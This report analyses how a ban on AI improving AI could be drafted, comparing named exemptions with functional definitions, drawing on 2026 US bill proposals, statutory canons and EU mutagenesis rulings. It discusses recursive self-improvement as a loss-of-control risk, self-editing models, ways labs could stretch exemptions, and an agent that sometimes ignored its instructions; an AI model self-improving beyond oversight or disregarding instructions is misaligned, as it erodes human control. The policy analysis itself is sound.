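# Technique Exemptions and Functional Definitions in Bans on AI Improving AI

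## What a ban on AI improving AI has to tell apart

Proposed bans on AI improving AI would forbid people to use one AI system to design, train, select or modify another, or to let a system do this to itself. Supporters fear a feedback loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. An AI system builds a more capable successor, which builds a better one in turn, and after enough rounds the people in charge may no longer understand or control the result.

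Engineers have used software to improve AI for years, mostly in ways that worry nobody. A program that tries twenty training settings overnight and keeps the best one is software improving AI, and so is a fleet of AI agents that plans and runs a company's research. A ban has to distinguish between the two in words that an engineer can apply before acting and a court can apply afterwards. The two main ways to do this are an exemption list, which names the techniques that stay legal, and a functional definition, which describes the forbidden conduct by what it does, whatever it is called. A functional definition might consider how autonomously the software works, how open-ended its search is, or whether each gain makes the next one easier.

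The question reached the US Congress in 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outstrip human understanding and control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A day later, the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and stressed that they wanted preparation and were not yet calling for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, a Washington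 think tank, also found the word "pacing" vague. They proposed first specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, which is a version of the problem that people drafting a ban face.

*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would track such research without banning it. Two September proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to modify their own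 functions. Days later, Representative Ro Khanna described a planned Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that recursively self-improve until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), which relays a CNBC report on a summary of the bill.

### Six activities, from tuning to research agents

The activities that such a law might affect can be roughly ranked, with hyperparameter tuning at the bottom. A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce its error on the training data. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training starts. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

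A simple model might have a single weight *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)², so the best value of *w* is 3. Training starts at *w* = 0, and each step subtracts the learning rate times the slope of the error, 2(*w* − 3), from *w*. At a learning rate of 0.1, *w* is 0.6 after one step, 1.08 after two and 2.68 after ten. At 0.01, it reaches only 0.55 after ten steps. At 1.1, each step overshoots by more than the last, and *w* is about −15.6 after ten. A tuning program tries all three learning rates, compares the errors and keeps 0.1. More refined tuners fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to pick the next setting to try, so the tuner may itself be a machine learning program. AutoML, short for automated machine learning, refers to software that chooses hyperparameters, network architectures or whole training pipelines.

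Architecture search is the next step up. It uses a program to choose a network's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and connections. An engineer first defines a search space, the set of designs the program may consider. For example, four possible depths, five widths and three ways of connecting the layers give 60 candidates. The program trains some or all of them and keeps the best. Real search spaces are far larger, and in some systems a neural network does the searching, but the program can only produce designs that the engineer's search space allows.

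A model can also improve another model by writing its training data. For example, one model writes worked solutions to mathematics problems, and a second model gets better by training on them. Engineers call this distillation when the aim is to pass a strong model's abilities to another, often smaller, model. The first model only writes text. It does not search through designs or change any code.

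The next case is a coding assistant that drafts training code at a programmer's request. The programmer then reads the draft, corrects it and adds it to the codebase. This is already the normal way to work at frontier companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025. Fortune (2026) added that Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These figures cover all kinds of production code and don't show how closely anyone read it. Even so, a ban that covered reviewed code from an assistant would halt most of the work at such a company as soon as it took effect.

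At a higher level, a language model evolves algorithms. The model receives a program and proposes variants of it, and a separate evaluator runs and scores each one. The best variants go into the next request, and the cycle repeats, perhaps thousands of times. If the program is the procedure that updates a network's weights during training, the language model is improving the way people train AI, including its own successors. A person picks the scoring method and may study the winner, but nobody reads every variant.

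Agents that choose and run AI experiments are at the top. They form a hypothesis, write the code to test it, launch the run, read the results and decide what to try next. Fist and colleagues divide AI research into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (deciding which experiments are worth trying). A coding assistant supplies only software engineering, while these agents supply both. There is less evidence that the agents have research taste, but it is not trivial. On an open problem in AI safety, with five to seven days to work, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers.

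The same report defines "automated AI R&D" as any use of AI to speed up AI research, and "fully automated AI R&D" as AI systems running the entire process. A ban that used the broad term would cover nearly everything on the ladder, possibly even the learning-rate tuner. The narrow term would miss a laboratory whose agents did 95% of the research and left the rest to people. A technique's position on the ladder also doesn't exactly match its danger. For example, data from a very strong model can improve a weaker one more than an agent can by running a week of trivial experiments.

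### The parts of a prohibition

Suppose a legislature wrote: "No person shall use an AI system to improve a frontier AI system, except by automated hyperparameter tuning." This sentence has most of the parts that any real clause needs, and each part can be flawed even if the others are sound.

The improver is the system that does the improving, here "an AI system". If the law defines AI as software that learns from data, a tuner counts as an improver if it fits a statistical model to its results but not if it tries settings at random, though both kinds do the same job. The campaign group ControlAI includes a rule against AIs improving AIs in its plan *A Narrow Path*. It approaches the problem of defining AI with its own term, "found systems", for software produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a person.

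The target is the system that gets improved. In Khanna's bill, as Stan describes it, the improver and the target are the same model, because the bill bans models that self-improve or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The precursor clause about a system modifying its own functions also treats improver and target as one system. Read literally, neither phrase covers a model that designs and trains a separate successor without changing its own weights, which is how most people picture the feedback loop. A court might read "recursively self-improve" more broadly, though a company's lawyers would argue against that reading.

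What a ban covers depends heavily on its verb. "Improve" implies a result, so a failed experiment might be lawful while a successful one is a crime. "Conduct" applies to whoever runs the research, whether or not it succeeds, but one could argue that an assistant drafting code on request isn't conducting research. "Facilitate" covers the assistant, and also the cloud company that rents out the chips. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a reporting bill from June 2026 quoted by Fist and colleagues, instead refers to an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" the research, development, evaluation, engineering or improvement of advanced AI. The word "materially" sets a threshold, which excludes small cases. Other thresholds are numerical, such as the amount of computation that went into the target.

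Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of exemption in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a set of submissions on California's AI policy by staff of the Institute for Law & AI. Carve-outs exclude a category from the law altogether. In exemption processes, someone applies criteria case by case, possibly long after the law has passed. Their sample carve-outs are all for kinds of actor: small businesses, fragile startups, open-source developers, cheap high-volume services and providers of social services. A carve-out for a technique is less familiar and harder to check, because a technique has no payroll or registration for an official to inspect.

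The remaining parts of a ban are the penalty and the body that decides what the words mean. Sanders and Casar's summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, provides for up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, with a new cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban. Khanna's bill would have an agency approve the activity in advance and would punish people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. These parts affect how vague a clause can acceptably be. An engineer can tolerate an unclear word if the worst outcome is a letter from a regulator, or if she can ask for a ruling first. If she risks prison and has no one to ask, she will give up lawful work that seems close to what the ban prohibits.

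### Rules, standards and the two drafting styles

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while much of a standard's content is set afterwards, when a court applies general words to what somebody did. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to apply, both for people deciding how to behave and for the court that judges them. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of a water supply. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into it, while a standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide later which ones those are.

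Suppose, with made-up figures, that a list of techniques takes 1,000 hours longer to write than a general formula, but each decision takes two hours longer under the formula. The list saves time overall once there are more than 500 decisions. Engineers tune hyperparameters so often that they would pass 500 almost at once, which favours settling that case in advance. But if new techniques force the legislature to rewrite the list every year, the extra 1,000 hours recur every year, and the list saves time only if there are more than 500 decisions a year. This calculation leaves out the harm done by wrong decisions under either kind of law.

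Exemption lists tend to resemble rules and functional definitions tend to resemble standards, but not always. Kaplow treats the difference as one of degree, since a standard becomes more like a rule if it comes with a partial list, stated criteria or a government study that everyone expects the court to follow. An exemption for "routine optimisation" is in substance a standard, even though it appears on a list. A functional definition that forbids software to change a model's training code for more than 24 hours without human approval is close to a pure rule. Standards are not necessarily subtler than rules, since a court with limited time may weigh fewer factors than a detailed regulation covers.

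Pure standards have a drawback here because courts settle their meaning only after the act, and people who want this ban believe that a single violation could be irreversible. A ruling on what "recursively self-improve" meant could come too late. Advance approval by an agency removes part of the problem. Kaplow notes that licensing changes his analysis because a licensing decision governs future conduct directly, which makes precision more valuable.

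Both styles can be over-inclusive, banning conduct the drafter did not target, or under-inclusive, allowing conduct the drafter meant to ban. The invented clause about frontier systems does both. It exempts only hyperparameter tuning, so it bans even reviewed code from a coding assistant, which few supporters of a ban want to stop. But a company whose research agents spend a month redesigning the training process could call that work hyperparameter tuning, because the term, read broadly, covers nearly any choice made before training begins. Whether either result is an error depends on where on the ladder the drafter meant to draw the line, which the September proposals, at least in summary, do not specify.

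### Four tests for a definition

In their part of the submissions from the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo, who speak for themselves and not for the Institute, give four criteria that can be used to compare wordings. Risk-tracking is how closely the feature named in the law goes together with the danger the law is about. Resilience to circumvention is how hard the definition is to game or avoid. Clarity is how surely a regulated party can predict whether the law applies to it, and how fast a regulator can settle doubts. Flexibility is how well a definition stays accurate over time, whether because the thing it describes doesn't change, because the definition adjusts automatically, or because someone can easily update it.

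Arnold and Bernardo devised these tests for a different purpose, to decide which models a law should cover. Their main example is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute does well on the first three tests. It correlates strongly with capability, it is hard to disguise, and tenfold differences leave little doubt about which models are covered. It adapts less well than a threshold based on what models can do. Capability and risk are closer to the concern behind such laws, but Weil and colleagues acknowledge that both are harder to measure and define.

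The four tests also apply to conduct, though imperfectly. A training run on thousands of chips leaves a large physical trace, but the only record of whether a person or an agent chose the next experiment may be a line in a company's internal log, or there may be no record at all. So it also matters whether an outsider can verify the feature. The California draft had already listed this as one of three considerations, which the four tests supplement.

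Some advocates of prohibition would put clarity first. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for stopping short of superintelligence. The eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, separates AI development that governments must prohibit from development that they must manage. Aguirre accepts grey areas in managed systems, which he expects strong institutions to handle, but for prohibited development he writes that "definitions should be as crisp as possible" and that verification and enforcement should be practical. He proposes a cap on computation, starting at 10²⁷ operations in total for any model output and 10²⁰ per second. In a note he adds that it would be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous development too, including systems "that can autonomously self-improve", but he gives no number or definition for this. He also concedes that the caps will become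 harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and that better algorithms, which the upper half of the ladder produces, may force the caps lower or make them irrelevant.

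## Exempting techniques by name

The simplest way to keep ordinary tuning legal is to name it. In a comment on *A Narrow Path*, one reader predicted that its rule against AIs improving AIs would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. An exemption list tries to avoid both outcomes by protecting the practices that engineers already depend on. The following clause is an illustration written for this report and comes from no bill:

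> No person shall carry out AI improving AI, except hyperparameter optimisation, neural architecture search and data augmentation. "AI improving AI" means using an AI system to design, train, select or modify itself or another AI system.

A "person" in a US federal statute normally includes a company but doesn't include an AI agent. If an agent launches a training run that nobody asked for, a prosecutor therefore has to show that someone at the company still carried it out. The four verbs in the definition also cover activities that few people would call recursive self-improvement. An AI system that shrinks a model to fit on a phone "modifies" it, and one that compares ten finished models and keeps the best "selects" one.

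If a ban uses the word "except" to exempt hyperparameter tuning, a US court in a civil case would usually expect a laboratory relying on the exception to prove that it applies. The laboratory would therefore need records showing that its software tuned hyperparameters and did nothing else.

The clause doesn't define the three exempt techniques. Data augmentation traditionally means making extra training examples by altering existing ones, such as by flipping or rotating photographs. The word "neural" limits the second exemption to neural networks, so it doesn't cover a program that searches for the best decision tree, an older and simpler kind of model. Joining the three names with "and" leaves unclear whether a laboratory may combine the techniques in one automated process.

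### Closed, open and conditional lists

As written, the list is closed and exempts only three techniques. A drafter could open it by writing "except techniques such as" or "except optimisation techniques, including". The US Copyright Act defines both "such as" and "including" as "illustrative and not limitative", and courts usually give them that meaning in other laws too. An open list can cover a technique that engineers invent after the law passes, but someone then has to decide what the new technique must have in common with the listed ones.

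A conditional list attaches a condition to each named technique. For example, the clause could exempt the three techniques only "where the objective is set by a person". Drafters already use conditional exemptions for other purposes. Under a draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, a company's use of a high-risk AI system did not count as algorithmic discrimination if it was "for the sole purpose" of testing itself for discrimination or otherwise complying with the law. A company that called its activity self-testing would therefore qualify only if it had no other purpose than these.

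### How courts read a list of exceptions

Courts have standard ways of reading lists, called canons of interpretation. One is expressio unius, the idea that naming some things excludes others. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andrus v. Glover Construction Co* (1980), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had given a road-repair contract to an Indian-owned company without advertising publicly for bids. Federal law required advertising, with fifteen exceptions, but allowed only seven of them for road work. The Bureau relied on the fifteenth, for purchases "otherwise authorized by law", which was not among the seven. The Court unanimously ruled against the Bureau, holding that when Congress lists exceptions to a general prohibition, "additional exceptions are not to be implied" without evidence that Congress wanted them.

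The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in Citicorp v. Brock (1987), which concerned a ban on selling or shipping goods made in breach of wage laws. The ban exempted two narrow groups of innocent parties, common carriers and good-faith purchasers. A lender with a claim on such goods argued that it was innocent too. The Court inferred from the two exemptions that the ban covered everyone else, innocent or not. Under the illustrative clause, a laboratory could expect the same answer if it argued that its unlisted technique was as harmless as tuning.

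If the list ended with "and other optimisation techniques", a court would probably apply ejusdem generis, the canon that general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind as the items before them. In Circuit City v. Adams (2001), the Supreme Court considered a 1925 arbitration law that exempted the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". The Court limited the last phrase to transport workers because seamen and railroad employees work in transport, though on its own the phrase might also cover a salesman at an electronics chain.

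In tuning, architecture search and augmentation, a person usually fixes the range of options in advance. None of the three needs a language model, and all were well established by 2020. Each of these shared features would put the exemption's boundary in a different place, so a judge who chose one would in effect be writing a functional definition.

Courts have also tended to read exceptions narrowly, so that they don't undo the general rule, and the Circuit City majority gave this as a further reason for its decision. This tendency has weakened. In Encino Motorcars v. Navarro (2018), the Supreme Court held that an overtime exemption for car salesmen, partsmen and mechanics also covered advisers who sell repair services. It refused to read the exemption narrowly because nothing in the law called for that. If breaking the ban is a crime, courts also apply the rule of lenity, resolving serious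 remaining doubts about the statute in the defendant's favour.

Any of these canons may give way if the context points to a different meaning, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* explains. For example, a court might read "hyperparameter optimisation" more narrowly than engineers do because of a preamble about preventing recursive self-improvement.

### How far "hyperparameter" stretches

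The least controversial hyperparameters are numbers, such as the learning rate. Engineers also use the term for a choice from a list, such as which optimiser to use. An optimiser is the rule that turns the slope of the error into a change in the weights. A training program might offer three optimisers, numbered 1 to 3, and tuning software can pick one as easily as it picks a learning rate.

But the menu a tuner chooses from can contain anything, including whole training programs. Suppose a language model writes 10,000 different training programs and saves them in numbered files. A tuner then searches for the best value of a setting called RECIPE, which runs from 1 to 10,000. The tuner is formally optimising a single whole number, but in substance it is choosing among 10,000 AI-designed ways to train AI. A prosecutor could still object to the model writing the files, but the company would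 say that this was just preparation for tuning.

Researchers already use the word "hyperparameter" broadly. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) compares nine methods of hyperparameter optimisation on a program that trains a small language model. To avoid picking the hyperparameters by hand, the researchers had a script collect every top-level setting with a fixed value and a name in capital letters. It found 14. Most were numbers such as learning rates and batch sizes, but they also included the number of layers, from 4 to 24, and the pattern of short-range and long-range attention across the layers, which are both parts of the architecture. One of the nine methods is an agent that rewrites the training script, and its instructions let it change anything in that file, including the architecture, the optimiser and the training loop.

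A company could cite this usage in court, and judges have taken bolder readings seriously. In *Andrus*, the government argued that a repaired road was a "product of Indian industry". The U.S. Supreme Court called this "fairly debatable" but ruled against the government on other grounds.

A drafter could respond by exempting particular settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training steps. That would close most of the gap, but the list would be long, and engineers keep adding new settings. Limiting the exemption to numerical settings wouldn't help, because a number can stand for anything, as it does in RECIPE.

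### Exempt steps that form a loop

A laboratory can also combine exempt steps into a process that nobody meant to exempt. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes instructions for its own retraining. In one experiment, the model is given a few solved examples of a visual puzzle and writes a "self-edit", which specifies how to rotate, flip or resize the examples to make more training data, what learning rate to use and how many times to go through the data. Ordinary training software follows these instructions to update the model's weights, and the updated model attempts an unsolved example. If it succeeds, the system trains the model to write more self-edits like that one.

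The researchers trained a small model this way on 11 puzzles and tested it on 8 others, with five self-edits for each. The updated model got the right answer after 72.5% of the self-edits, compared with 20% for a model that had not practised writing them. The test was small, the model could solve the puzzles with the right settings, and a configuration designed by people still did better.

Every choice in these self-edits is either a hyperparameter or a form of data augmentation, so the clause exempts it. The clause doesn't mention the outer loop, in which the model learns to choose better training for itself, and its wording supports both sides of a dispute over whether the loop is exempt. A prosecutor would argue that the loop is an AI system training itself, which isn't on the list of exempt techniques. The defence would answer that the loop is just a way to optimise hyperparameters and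 augmentation.

In a second experiment, the model wrote out the implications of a passage and trained on them. It then answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without the text in its prompt, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Calling this "data augmentation" stretches the term too, since a written inference is arguably a new example and not an altered one.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be arbitrary code, including code that improves the software around the model. Its experiments cover only training data and hyperparameters, because the full range of designs is hard to build and evaluate. The kind of self-modification most practical for researchers is therefore also the kind the list comes closest to exempting.

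Much larger projects can also fall almost entirely within the listed exemptions. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), two language-model agents designed experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, and the system completed 10,469 of them in 27 days. The agents could choose among 108,000 combinations of network components, training settings and loss functions (formulas for the error that training reduces), and could adjust finer settings such as how much noise to add to the data. The three exemptions cover most of these choices, and they also cover the choice of loss function if picking from a menu counts as setting a hyperparameter. Yet such a project is near the top of the ladder of activities that a ban might cover.

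Routine maintenance is the part of Li's project most clearly outside the list. When a run crashed, a language model diagnosed the error and proposed a patch, which worked the first time in 52 of 64 attempts. Read literally, the clause would forbid the agents to fix a bug, even though it would let them spend a month redesigning a model.

Li also found that the choice of architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in results, and hyperparameters for 6%. On a second dataset, architecture's share was 75%. Exempting architecture search may therefore allow far more improvement than exempting hyperparameter tuning, at least when the available components differ as much as these did. A drafter could forbid laboratories from combining the exempt techniques, but this would also ban ordinary AutoML programs that choose an architecture and a learning rate together.

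### A language model as the tuner

A technique can keep its name when a different kind of system carries it out. One standard tuner, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), divides past trials into good and bad ones, then looks for settings that are common among the good trials and rare among the bad. It uses no other information about neural networks. A language model can take over this job by reading the past results, and often the logs, and proposing what to try next. It can also draw on what it learned about machine learning during its training.

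*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models and three conventional tuners the same 30 machine learning tasks, with five attempts per task to improve on a working baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished ahead of the baseline on 76.7% of the tasks, random search on 48.9% and TPE on 40.0%. The comparison probably overstates the language model's advantage, because five attempts give TPE little to learn from and the score depends on the last attempt, whereas an engineer using TPE would keep the best one.

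With more time, conventional methods did better. Ferreira and colleagues gave each method 24 hours and measured how well the resulting model predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. TPE, a conventional method, reached 0.9768. The agent that rewrites the training script reached 0.9770 with Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller language model that could change only the 14 settings reached 0.9904, worse than random search. The best score, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 took about 30% of the turns and a conventional tuner took the rest.

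More recent results are more favourable to language models, though not uniformly. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a language-model tuner reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial, while TPE's best result in 30 trials was 0.9808. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) compared the two on models that simulate physical equations. TPE's error was a median of 1.91 times the language model's in one group of tests and 2.50 times in another, even though TPE had 25% more trials. But for tabular data, *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) traced the language model's apparent advantage to the good default settings it started from. Conventional search with the same defaults caught up within a few trials and then overtook it.

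Researchers call all of these methods hyperparameter optimisation, which matters more for the clause than which method works best. A company could have its most capable model choose the settings for its next frontier training run and remain within the exemption. For a ban passed today, this would be true even if a court gave the term the meaning it had when the legislature passed the ban, because the term already covers tuning by language models. The Supreme Court took this approach in New Prime v. Oliveira (2019), when it gave "contracts of employment" in the 1925 arbitration law the meaning it had in 1925.

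Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) give the language model more control in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*. A conventional tuner follows a policy that someone fixed before the run. Their agent, Sara, uses such a tuner as a tool and can change the policy during the run. It can narrow the range of settings, override the tuner's suggestions, or turn a limit, such as a cap on computation, into a goal. On a standard set of tuning tasks, Sara started faster than a good conventional tuner and ended with very similar results, so the main change is that the language model can make decisions that were previously fixed in advance.

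Requiring a person to set the goal would exclude little of this. Sara would fail the requirement if it changed the goal on its own initiative, but not if a person asked for the change. People chose the measure of success for SEAL, Li's agents and the agent that rewrites training code, so all of them would pass. These systems differ from ordinary tuning mostly in how they pursue a goal, but the requirement covers only who chose it.

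### Harmless work that no list names

A closed list also bans new practices that hardly anyone would want to stop, such as tuning the routines that run a model's calculations on a chip. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a language model and TPE each had 50 trials per task to find the fastest way for a graphics chip to divide up two common calculations. TPE won on 14 of 18 tasks. The settings affect how long a calculation takes but leave its result essentially unchanged. They aren't training settings, architecture or data, so the clause would ban tuning them if a court treated the routines as part of an AI system. An engineer could then lawfully use a program to tune a learning rate but commit a crime by using it to tune these routines. A supporter of the ban might reply that faster calculations make large training runs cheaper. That is true, but the clause would apply equally to a student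 speeding up a toy model.

*GrowthHacker* (2025) provides a less debatable case. It used language-model agents to edit code for off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how well a new decision rule would have worked. The agents tried to reduce the error in these estimates, and they completed between 89.5% and 98.1% of their runs. A shop might use the improved code to choose between two product recommendation systems before trying either on customers. This could count as using AI to "select" an AI system, and none of the three exemptions covers it.

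An open list might protect both practices, but only after a court had decided what counted as similar. With a closed list, the legislature or a regulator with the power to amend it has to keep adding names. The EU's exemption for mutagenesis, which alters organisms by inducing mutations, raised a similar problem when newer techniques appeared.

### The case for a list

Despite these failures, a list tells most people clearly what they may do. An engineer who wants to try twenty learning rates can see that the statute exempts "hyperparameter optimisation" and go ahead. The disputes over menus, self-edits and research agents concern borderline uses of the term, and most tuning clearly falls within it. A test based on autonomy or recursive gain would require the engineer to assess her own project, and she might reasonably get it wrong. US courts can also strike down criminal laws that fail to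 give people fair notice of what they forbid. A named exemption can provide some of the crispness Aguirre wants, even if the ban itself is vague.

A list also reduces the legal work of compliance. A company can write one policy that approves the named techniques and send only unusual projects to its lawyers. Without a list, it might have to assess each experiment. A list helps small laboratories most, since they may have no lawyer. Khanna's bill would protect them differently, because its new agency would, according to Stan, focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The illustrative clause has no such limit, so a university group with one graphics card would depend entirely on the exemptions.

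An exemption can also make inspection easier if it specifies what the software may change. Huai and colleagues, for example, let their agents change only settings on a predefined list, and only to permitted values. The data, the measure of success and the evaluation code stayed fixed. A separate program checked each proposal before running it and recorded every configuration and result. With records like these, an inspector could confirm that an agent had only tuned settings, without judging how autonomous it was or how much its work might speed up later research.

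The limits need to be in the software because an agent may not follow written instructions. Brunzema and colleagues told Sara to reason about each trial separately, but it still sometimes ran trials in batches. They concluded that full enforcement would require constraints in the tool itself. A regulator could make such constraints a condition of the exemption. The regulator would also have to control which settings a laboratory may list, since a setting called RECIPE would pass every automatic check.

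## How lists of techniques fared in two European laws

EU law has exempted named techniques of genetic modification for decades. The exemption is now in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which requires a risk assessment and official consent before anyone releases a genetically modified organism (GMO) into the environment or sells one. Critics feared that the list of techniques exempted too much. In 2021 the European Commission instead used a list of techniques to define what counted as artificial intelligence under its proposed AI Act. Critics thought that this list covered too much, and the legislature dropped it before the Act passed.

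### Mutagenesis before and after gene editing

The directive defines a GMO functionally, as any organism other than a human being whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating ...". It adds three lists of techniques. An open list gives examples that count as genetic modification, such as inserting DNA prepared outside the organism. A closed list names techniques that don't count, such as in vitro fertilisation. The third, Annex I B, names techniques that count but whose products the directive exempts, and its first entry is the single word "mutagenesis".

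For mutagenesis, breeders traditionally exposed seeds or plants to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations (changes in the DNA), and then grew the results to look for something useful. The annex exempts the technique only if it does not involve recombinant nucleic acids (roughly, DNA or RNA that someone has spliced together) or GMOs made by methods outside the annex. The reason for the exemption appears only in recital 17 of the preamble, which states that the directive should not apply to techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have "a long safety record". The annex does not mention conventional use or a safety record.

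The term "mutagenesis" later came to cover gene editing too. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti describe tools for changing DNA at a chosen place. The best known is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. If a breeder uses CRISPR to change or delete a few letters of a plant's DNA, the result is a mutation, and biologists call the process targeted or directed mutagenesis. Lawyers could argue about whether gene editing met the annex's condition, since some methods use recombinant DNA and others don't. But nobody had amended the annex, and on its face it now covered a far more precise technique than the ones breeders used when the exemption was written. The term "hyperparameter optimisation" also came to cover more when language models took over the tuning.

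### How the Court of Justice narrowed one word

In March 2015 a French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and eight associations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to strike down the French rule that copied the exemption and to stop farmers growing herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape bred by mutagenesis. They argued that new forms of mutagenesis could make crops herbicide-tolerant, just as transgenesis (inserting a gene from another species) could, but were subject to none of the safeguards. The French government replied that the risks came from how farmers used the crops and that directed mutations resembled spontaneous ones. The Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice what the exemption meant.

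The Court's Advocate General, who advises it independently before it rules, favoured the broad reading. According to Inf'OGM, a French news site that follows GMO policy, he saw no link between the mutagenesis exemption and recital 17. On that view, any form of mutagenesis that met the annex's condition was exempt, however new it was.

The judges disagreed. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2018), the Court of Justice of the EU started from the functional definition. The court reasoned that chemicals, radiation and gene editing all alter genetic material in ways that don't occur naturally, so all the organisms they produce are GMOs. The open list of modification techniques doesn't mention mutagenesis, but the words "inter alia" show that the list is incomplete, and Annex I B calls mutagenesis a technique of genetic modification.

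The exemption was harder to interpret. The Court read it strictly because it departs from the general rule, an approach the US Supreme Court has recently dropped. It found that the general word "mutagenesis" did not show conclusively which techniques the legislature had meant, so it turned to recital 17. It concluded that the exemption covers only forms of mutagenesis that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record. The exemption therefore did not cover techniques that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since 2001.

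Two of the Court's reasons concerned what the new techniques could do. Directly modifying a plant's genes could have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and it could produce new varieties "at a rate and in quantities quite unlike" those of random mutagenesis. A prosecutor could make similar arguments about Li's research agents, even though an exemption list would cover most of their choices.

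The strict reading also protected the exemption from a constitutional challenge. The Conseil d'État had asked whether exempting all mutagenesis would breach the precautionary principle in the EU treaties, under which the EU should guard against serious risks before the science is certain. The Court of Justice didn't need to answer because it had narrowed the exemption.

Many plant scientists were dismayed. EU Law Analysis (2018), a legal blog, collected reactions that included "catastrophic" and "absurd". It also quoted Stefan Jansson, a plant scientist who was growing gene-edited cabbage: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." He objected that the ruling had changed a plant's legal status although the plant was the same. The Court had instead considered whether there was enough experience with the technique to skip the risk assessment.

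The annex still contained the single word, but the exemption now depended on a technique's history, which is closer to a functional test. The Court could do this because the legislature had recorded its reason for the exemption in recital 17, without which the Advocate General's reading would have been much harder to reject. Drafters of an exemption for hyperparameter tuning could also write their reason into the law. A court could use that reason to exclude a tuner that chooses among AI-written training programs if the reason is that a person fixes the range of options in advance, but not if it is only that engineers need to tune their models.

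### A second ruling on what counts as new

The 2018 ruling left two possible tests for exemption: whether a technique appeared or was mostly developed after 2001, which the Court had treated as grounds for exclusion, and whether it had a record of safe use, which a newer technique could build over time. The law firm Bristows, in *Are organisms that are the product of mutagenesis subject to the GMO Directive on deliberate release?*, thought it remained to be seen whether newer techniques would become exempt as they came into wider use and proved safe. That could take a long time in the EU, because breeders who must seek consent for every release will make fewer releases.

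The next dispute concerned in vitro random mutagenesis, which used an old method of causing mutations in a newer setting. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies status of in vitro random mutagenesis* explains that breeders can apply radiation or chemicals in vivo, to a whole plant or part of one, or in vitro, to cells in a laboratory from which they then regrow a plant. The Conseil d'État had read the 2018 ruling as depending on when a technique appeared or mainly developed, which put the in vitro version under the directive. After objections to this reading, the Conseil d'État went back to the Court of Justice.

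The Court of Justice of the EU answered the question in February 2023. *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), the Court's press release on the case, explains that an in vitro application is exempt if breeders have conventionally used the same technique in vivo and it has a long safety record there. Growing cells in a dish does not by itself remove the exemption. A new feature removes it only if it can cause genetic changes that differ, in kind or in how fast they occur, from those caused by the established technique.

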